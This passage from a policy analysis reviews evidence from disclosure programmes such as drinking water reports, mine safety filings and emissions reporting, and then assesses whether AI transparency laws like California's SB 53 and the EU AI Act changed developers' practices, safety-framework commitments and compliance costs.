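To find out whether disclosure changes behaviour, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Many use difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed among organisations that had to disclose, then subtract the change among similar organisations that did not have to. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the requirement.

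American drinking water is a good test case. In 1996 Congress required local water systems to report annually to customers on contaminants and violations of safety standards, starting with results for 1998. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, and those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Smaller systems only had to provide a copy on request.

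Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). Larger systems, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent compared with smaller systems. These are large effects for a mailing, but they come from one state, and large systems differ from small ones in other ways, such as how many engineers they employ.

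*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the analysis with 46,900 systems nationwide. It matched each system with more than 500 customers to a smaller one in the same region with the same type of ownership and water source and a similar record of violations. After the rule took effect, the larger systems had 0.023 fewer health violations a year on average, while their smaller matches had about 0.016 more. The difference of 0.039 is about 31 percent of the larger systems' earlier average of 0.127. A fuller statistical model estimated a 33 percent reduction, which lasted for at least the four years studied.

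The national study also complicates the Massachusetts result. Publishing a report reduced violations, but there was only weak evidence that mailing it or posting it online reduced them further.

It is unclear why the reports worked. Customers can't switch to another water company, and systems responded about equally whether their customers were rich or poor, Democratic or Republican. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that customer pressure was the main cause and suspect that water systems learned to manage their operations better. But Bennear and Olmstead had pointed out in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that the systems already had to report violations to the state, so compiling them for customers told managers nothing new. Perhaps managers paid more attention to a violation once they had to explain it to their neighbors.

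The data have flaws too. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76 percent of health violations to the federal database. If larger systems became less likely than smaller ones to have their violations recorded, some of the measured improvement would not be real. Earlier research also found water systems sampling strategically. If the rules allow bacteria in no more than 5 percent of monthly samples, a system with three bad samples out of 50 is in violation. It can comply by taking ten more samples that test clean, without making the water any safer.

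### Mine safety

After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mine owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government had already been publishing the same records on a website for ten years, so any effect of the requirement would come from putting them in front of investors.

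*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to these companies with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The fall in injuries is the more convincing result, because inspectors might have become more lenient about citations. Labor productivity also fell, which cost coal mines about 0.9 percent of revenue.

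Investors seem to have been part of the reason mining companies changed their behaviour. When a company had to file an immediate report of an imminent danger at a mine, its share price fell by an average of 0.41 percent, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Investors reacted more strongly to a citation when it appeared in a financial filing as well as on the government website.

The main weakness of the study is that the rule followed a disaster. Public anger might have pushed listed companies to improve safety more than small private ones, even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues tested this using a 2006 mine safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but covered all mines. They found no difference between the two groups after that law, which makes public anger a less likely explanation.

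Part of this effect might carry over to AI. A listed developer's share price could fall after a bad transparency report, but not because of a summary that only the Office of Emergency Services had seen.

### Greenhouse gases

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of power plants, refineries and factories to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) estimates that facilities reduced emissions by 7.9 percent after the agency began publishing their data. The evidence suggests that managers compared their plants with their competitors' and saw room to improve. They also appear to have worried that Congress would regulate emissions later.

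Such comparisons work only if companies report the same quantity in the same way. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every plant, but no comparable unit exists for the risk from an AI model. Developers might still learn from each other's public reports, for example by discovering that a competitor tests for a danger they had not considered.

Reductions at the reporting plants can overstate the benefit. The program covers only facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons a year. Power plants above that threshold cut their emission rates by about 7 percent, but companies that also owned smaller plants shifted emissions to those, leaving no reduction across the company as a whole. If AI reporting rules use a compute threshold, developers could similarly keep risky work out of their reports by doing it below the threshold.

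Britain has required listed companies to disclose their emissions in annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies reduced emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Much of the data on individual plants was already in a public register, so the rule mainly made it easier to link plants to their owners.

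The size of the British effect is less certain than its direction, because reasonable choices of method can double or halve the estimate. An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues put the effect at 14 to 18 percent, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16 percent for the same law.

### Fracking

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. From 2010 on, many US states required them to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare places where the rules had taken effect with places where they had not.

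Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon found in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023) that rivers and streams had significantly lower concentrations of salts typical of fracking wastewater after mandatory disclosure began. Companies also polluted less per unit of oil or gas, used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. The effect seems to have depended on public pressure, which local groups and newspapers could apply more easily once they knew who was drilling where.

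This study's great strength is that the companies being judged did not produce the water measurements. But few streams have regular monitoring, and states often tightened other drilling rules in the same years, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disclosure. Companies could also withhold some chemicals as trade secrets, so the results show the effect of incomplete disclosure, which is somewhat encouraging for AI laws because they allow similar redactions.

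### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known American disclosure program and one of the hardest to evaluate. In 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year. The EPA publishes the figures in the inventory.

Reported releases of toxic chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, and supporters of disclosure have often credited the US Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory's first publication surprised investors. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies listed in it lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out.

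But nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline the inventory caused. There are no comparable figures from before the program, and factories across the country started reporting at the same time. Other laws, including the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, also reduced pollution in this period.

Some of the reported decline may not have happened. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, such as 10,000 pounds a year. If it reduces its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero, though it pollutes almost as much as before. Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could explain as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

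In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reported emissions with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the readings. They also checked whether the reported numbers followed Benford's law, a pattern in many natural data sets where 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed the pattern, but the companies' figures did not, which suggests that some companies were guessing or making numbers up.

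Regulators have no instrument that measures what happens inside an AI developer the way an air monitor measures pollution. Bommasani and colleagues called for independent checks on AI companies based partly on the history of the consumer products and energy industries.

### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers favored restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The policy became one of the most widely cited examples of successful disclosure.

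Sixteen years later, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Using better data and methods, they no longer found that grading reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They found the same apparent effect in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

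Restaurants may well have become cleaner, and the reanalysis does not show that grades are useless, but it casts serious doubt on the claim that they prevented illness. Studies of AI disclosure could easily make the same mistake, because legislators tend to act after a frightening event, and their law will appear to have worked if the following year is quieter.

Rising scores can also mislead. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, so the grades did little to help customers choose. Inspectors may inflate grades to avoid giving a bad one in person.

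### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon sees. A surgeon could therefore improve their published rate by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere, before and after the two states' report cards came out. They found signs that surgeons in the two states had shifted toward healthier patients. More patients had surgery overall, but sicker patients received less effective care, and their health suffered. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

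Eric Peterson and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 1998 that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly New Yorkers had fallen faster than in the country as a whole. They found no sign that high-risk patients had lost access to surgery or had to leave the state for it. But Peterson's team followed only patients who had surgery, whereas Dranove's also considered heart attack patients who might have needed it. If surgeons were turning away the sickest people, Peterson's study could have missed much of the harm.

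AI developers can avoid bad results more easily than surgeons could, because they choose their own tests. If a law made them publish how often a model helped with dangerous requests, they could drop the hardest requests from the test and report a better score. A fixed set of tests would prevent this, but developers could then train their models specifically for those tests.

### When disclosure works

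Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it usually fails when it is meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to medical treatment. Most people don't read the documents, and many who do can't understand or use them. Each new disclosure also leaves less attention for the others. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure seems cheap, offends almost nobody and lets them appear to have solved a problem.

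Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies well to an AI developer's 200-page system card if it is meant for a customer choosing a chatbot. It is weaker when the readers are specialists. Investors, journalists and environmental groups read the mining and fracking disclosures on behalf of people who never would, and a regulator with expert staff could read an AI filing in the same way. Their warning about legislators may be more relevant. A state that passes a reporting law can claim to have dealt with AI risk even if it gives the regulator too little money to study the reports.

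Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compares disclosure policies in many fields. They describe a cycle of action and response. People first have to receive information they care about, in a form and at a time that fits a decision they already make, and then act on it. The company then has to notice their reaction, connect it to the disclosure and be able to improve. If any step fails, the policy achieves little.

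The cycle explains much of the evidence. Investors see mining companies' filings when deciding whether to buy shares, and managers notice when the share price falls. Disengagement reports failed at the first step, because readers could not learn what they wanted to know from the numbers. Surgeons responded to the published rates, but some seem to have changed which patients they accepted because that was easier than improving their results. Water reports fit less well, since violations fell even though customers had few ways to react.

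Fung and colleagues also stress that disclosure systems must keep improving or they become less effective, as companies learn to work around them and the information goes out of date. California took 12 years to replace its disengagement reports, although companies and researchers had criticized them for much of that time. A reporting rule for AI would probably need revision far more often.

### Filing without publication

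A confidential filing cannot create pressure from customers, investors or neighbours. It can change a company's behaviour only if the agency that reads it acts on it, or if preparing it makes the company think harder.

Studies of public disclosure offer some indirect evidence on this, because in several cases officials had the information before the public received it in a new form.

| Program | Who had the information before | What the rule added | Change afterwards |
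|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | State regulators | Reports to customers | About 33 percent fewer health violations |
| Mine safety | Anyone who checked a government website | Safety records in financial reports | 11 percent fewer citations, 13 percent fewer injuries |
| British carbon reporting | Largely public, plant by plant | Company totals in annual reports | About 8 percent lower emissions |

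In all three cases, publishing the information more widely or conveniently seems to have had an effect that the earlier reporting had not. The earlier reporting may also have had effects, but none of the studies measured what would have happened without it.

Greenhouse gas reporting comes closer to a direct test. American facilities first reported their 2010 emissions to the EPA in 2011, and the agency did not publish them until January 2012. Tomar found that publication reduced emissions, but found no significant evidence that measuring them and filing them in confidence did. The EPA had little power to act on the reports at the time, though, and the confidential period was short compared with the years it can take to rebuild a factory. Confidential reports might have more effect if the agency receiving them could order changes.

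Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler compared public and private reports in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003). A Wisconsin group published quality ratings for 24 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to receive their ratings privately or receive none. Hospitals with published ratings made more effort to improve, especially where they had scored badly. But the private ratings went only to the hospitals, not to a regulator, so the study shows the effect of private reports only when nobody outside can act on them.

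The most encouraging evidence for confidential filing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to send the pollution regulator annual reports from private auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that pollution was just within the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

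These factories changed without needing public pressure, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down and finally had accurate reports. The experiment supports the proposals in California for the state to assign evaluators to AI developers, although smoke from a chimney is much easier to measure than the risk from a model. It also suggests that giving Cal OES more filings would achieve little unless someone checked them and the state could act on the findings.

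## Whether reporting rules have changed what AI developers do

A reporting law could lead an AI company to publish more, do better safety work, or delay or alter a release. It could also lead the company to rewrite its documents and change nothing else. So far there is good evidence that companies have produced new documents and wording, but much less evidence that they have changed how they develop models.

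It is hard to tell what the laws caused. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's main duties cover only five to eight companies, whereas studies of drinking water could compare thousands of water systems under different rules. The duties began for all of the companies on the same day, and most were also preparing for the EU's rules. Anthropic issued a new compliance framework on December 19, 2025, and xAI revised its framework on December 30, so a comparison that starts on January 1, when SB 53 took effect, would miss both.

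The models were also changing quickly. A company might add hacking tests because a law requires it to describe its risk assessments, or because its latest model is much better at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

### How much companies disclose

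The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and the company can then respond. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

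The 2025 fall is partly a result of harder questions. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

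The researchers gathered companies' disclosures before SB 53 took effect, so these scores cannot show the law's effect but are useful as a baseline. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about data, compute and other resources used in development. Those scores may improve little in a later edition even if every company obeys SB 53, because the law barely covers those subjects.

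Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored about 11 points higher on average than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code increased disclosure, because it came out midway through the scoring and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues think the code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. They did find a change in content. Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework.

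California's training-data law, AB 2013, is a clearer example of a law that led companies to publish new documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted statements in response, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", which does not specify the amount or purpose. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Readers can learn little from these statements about any particular model.

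### Fuller frameworks with weak commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety as well as openness. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But they judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. They also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff begin using a model widely.

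The overall grades do not suggest a general improvement in safety. Since the previous edition, Anthropic had stayed at C+, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, and xAI had fallen from D to F. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code, was the only company to improve, from D to D+. Mistral, a French company that had signed the whole code, came last.

These grades are expert judgments, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The grades also cover matters outside the reporting laws, such as military work and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still receive a poor grade. The reviewers finished collecting evidence two months before the EU could begin fining developers, so a later edition would be a better test of the European rules.

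### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of 12 developers and compared successive versions from seven of them. Zhu traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. Changing "we will" to "we may", for example, weakens a commitment.

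Before 2026, 78 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 percent from January 2026 on. Companies added 121 new commitments in the later period, up from 52, although Meta alone accounted for 57 of the 121. These figures fit the Future of Life Institute's finding that frameworks became more complete but their commitments did not become much firmer.

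The table shows some of the most important changes.

| Developer and date | Earlier commitment | Later version | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | None found for this change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | None found for this change |
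| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for automated AI research illustrated by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training until security is adequate | Delay as needed while Anthropic has a significant lead | Defended more realistic unilateral commitments |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Alignment with "regulatory obligations" |
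| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated the change in its log |
| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a named test | Criteria without that number | None found |

The percentages should be read with some caution. Zhu gives every commitment equal weight, so holding a meeting less often counts as much as dropping a promise to pause. A change that strengthens one part of a commitment and weakens another counts as a weakening. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share counted as weakening across the whole period from 75 to 70 percent. AI models helped with the first round of coding and did the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently.

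Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision told readers what had changed. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in the five afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that SB 53's duty to justify changes made them easier to spot.

This is partly because the law does not require a developer to list each change. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its pause commitments in February 2026, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

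xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more direct question of compliance. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no public account of them. If SB 53 covers xAI as a large developer and those changes materially modified its framework, the company had 30 days to publish a justification. Zhu's search does not prove a violation, but it would give the attorney general a good reason to ask.

Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Companies could meet much of this requirement with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy that shows all additions and deletions. Anthropic has published such copies for five revisions, but not for its largest revision, which it made in February 2026.

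### Whether the laws only wrote down existing practice

Many observers thought SB 53 would change little because the largest companies already did what it required. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said they were "basically already doing these things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Brookings says much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for this reason.

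The main developers had published their safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, many after making voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Reports on individual models were less common. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies in their 2025 index (Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs) had tested their main model for risks before release and reported the results when they released it. Google, Meta and xAI did not do both, and they also did not name the outside parties they hired to evaluate risk.

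SB 53 requires transparency reports to cover risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, which may be more than Google, Meta and xAI were doing in mid-2025. The gap could be smaller than it looks, since a short summary might satisfy the law but not the index. SB 53 also created a new legal duty for every large developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

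Supporters of the law reply that writing existing practice into law is useful because companies might otherwise abandon it. The transparency index shows that this risk is real. Average scores rose by 21 points in 2024, when companies submitted reports voluntarily, but many of the same companies declined to take part a year later.

Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer legally withdraw its framework altogether or release a frontier model without a transparency report. But it can remove almost any particular promise from the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not require it to keep them.

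### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

Some critics worry that SB 53 could make frameworks worse because it penalizes companies for breaking their own promises. A company that promises to stop training when a model passes a precise test takes on much more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate measures." Lawyers may therefore advise companies to remove numbers, deadlines and firm consequences, even if engineers find them useful.

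Microsoft's revision is the clearest evidence that legal requirements can lower a voluntary standard. The company had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but it seems to have replaced that promise with the yearly review that SB 53 and the EU code both set as a minimum. The harm is probably small, because a company can still revise its framework sooner.

xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty also fits the theory, though the company gave no reason. The old limit was not demanding, since it accepted any dishonesty rate below one in two. But an outsider could test whether xAI had met it. The new version refers to a "margin of security" and asks whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, terms that resemble those in the EU code. It may have moved closer to the code's language while becoming harder to check.

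The reason for Anthropic's February revision is less clear. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and argued that the whole industry would have to address some risks together. This suggests that competition mattered more than legal liability. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Companies may also find such pledges harder to keep as their models approach the limits that would trigger a pause, whether or not the pledges are legally binding.

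Anthropic had also put its pause commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording on updates. If only the compliance document counts as the framework required by law, the company could have left those commitments in place with little added legal risk, which weakens the case that SB 53 caused the change. However, a court might not treat the two documents as separate, particularly if the company relied on both when deciding whether to release a model.

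Separate documents can also lower standards by replacing specific commitments with vaguer ones. Anthropic's earlier policy called for plans to audit its security, with independent checks, sampling and tests by renowned experts. Anthropic removed those details from the policy in February 2026, and the nearest equivalent in its compliance framework is a statement that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The company may still do everything it did before, but a broken promise would now be harder to show. OpenAI also published a governance framework separate from its Preparedness Framework in 2026, about three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

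The strongest evidence against the theory is that companies were already weakening their commitments before SB 53. In October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed the law, Anthropic softened its original promise to pause. If fear of enforcement were the main cause, the share of changes that weakened commitments should have risen in 2026, but it fell slightly. Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 probably does not cover, weakened 11 commitments and strengthened 4. That comparison is only suggestive, because South Korea has its own AI law.

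The worry is reasonable but explains only some of the changes. The baseline standards proposed in California's November 2026 report would address it better than removing the penalties would.

### Traces of the EU AI Act on Hugging Face

Smaller developers' responses are easier to count because many share their work on Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the site's public models, datasets and applications for mentions of the EU's AI Act, including more than 4.2 million documentation pages and one million discussions. The search covered repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Two researchers classified each mention by hand.

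Only 1,394 documentation pages, or 0.033 percent, contained a relevant mention. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners said their model complied, while others told users that compliance was their responsibility. Few explained what they had done to comply.

The study's low figure suggests that the law had not yet visibly changed documentation across the site, but it does not show that 99.97 percent of developers ignored the law. Many repositories contain small models or datasets to which few of the law's duties apply, and free open-source models have a partial exemption. A developer might also have added the required information without naming the act.

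The study also suggests that public scrutiny can be limited. The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged violations of the act, ten of them started by one user. Other users reported that person as spam in three cases, and owners hid two of the discussions. A regulator that relied on the public to find faulty documentation would have received few useful leads.

### Whether any release changed

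The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators on Hugging Face, withdrew support for them partly to prepare for "upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act. It also wanted to simplify its range of models and might have retired these two anyway, so this is at most a small example of a company dropping old products to avoid the work of making them comply.

The best-known interruption to a frontier release, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, resulted from export controls rather than a reporting duty. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began only after OpenAI had released the model.

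Outsiders could easily miss a delay caused by a reporting rule. A company that postpones a launch by a week to finish its transparency report does not have to tell anyone. Staff might also find a problem while preparing the report and fix it before launch, which would be one of the law's most useful effects. Regulators could learn of these cases by asking companies to record any release they postponed or altered during a risk assessment, and why.

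Release dates could also provide some evidence. If developers regularly launched models in the United States several weeks earlier than in Europe, the more detailed reports the EU requires might be one reason. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of reporting from the effects of privacy law, translation and commercial strategy.

### What compliance costs

The main direct cost of reporting is staff time. The transparency index gives a rough idea of the work involved. Companies had four weeks to answer its 100 questions, with extensions of up to two weeks. Employees had to collect information from different teams and check what the company was willing to publish. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. A report under SB 53 covers fewer subjects, but lawyers are likely to check it more carefully because a false statement can lead to a penalty.

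Updates add to the work of reporting. Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of this work falls on the people who design and run safety tests, since they know what the results mean. Writing a report is useful if it makes them notice a gap in the tests, but mostly a waste of their time if they are rewording the same result for several agencies.

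Templates can reduce the work of drafting a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers text they can copy freely and marks which parts come from the EU code and which from SB 53. Between August and November 2025, METR added a section on reporting risks from internal use. METR warns that it does not consider the example state-of-the-art or enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company that uses it could still need to do much more to make its models safe.

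The burden of reporting depends heavily on a company's size. Suppose documentation takes two employees a year and costs $400,000. That is 0.08 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, reported to the transparency index that building its main model cost $7 million to $8 million. The same documentation would add about 5 percent to that cost.

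SB 53 spares most small companies this expense, but they may face some of it indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors worry that costs will rise if customers and buyers start to expect similar documents from start-ups. Other investors see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Small companies can also gain from openness. Writer scored 72 on the transparency index and AI21 Labs scored 66, compared with OpenAI's 35, possibly because business customers want to know more about a model before they build on it.

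Unclear rules can cost a small developer more than a long form does, because the developer may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the form applies. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one owner who claimed that a model was outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI because it had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the act. The researchers suggest that Hugging Face could automatically check whether a repository needs compliance documents and offer a template, which would save thousands of developers from each having to work this out.
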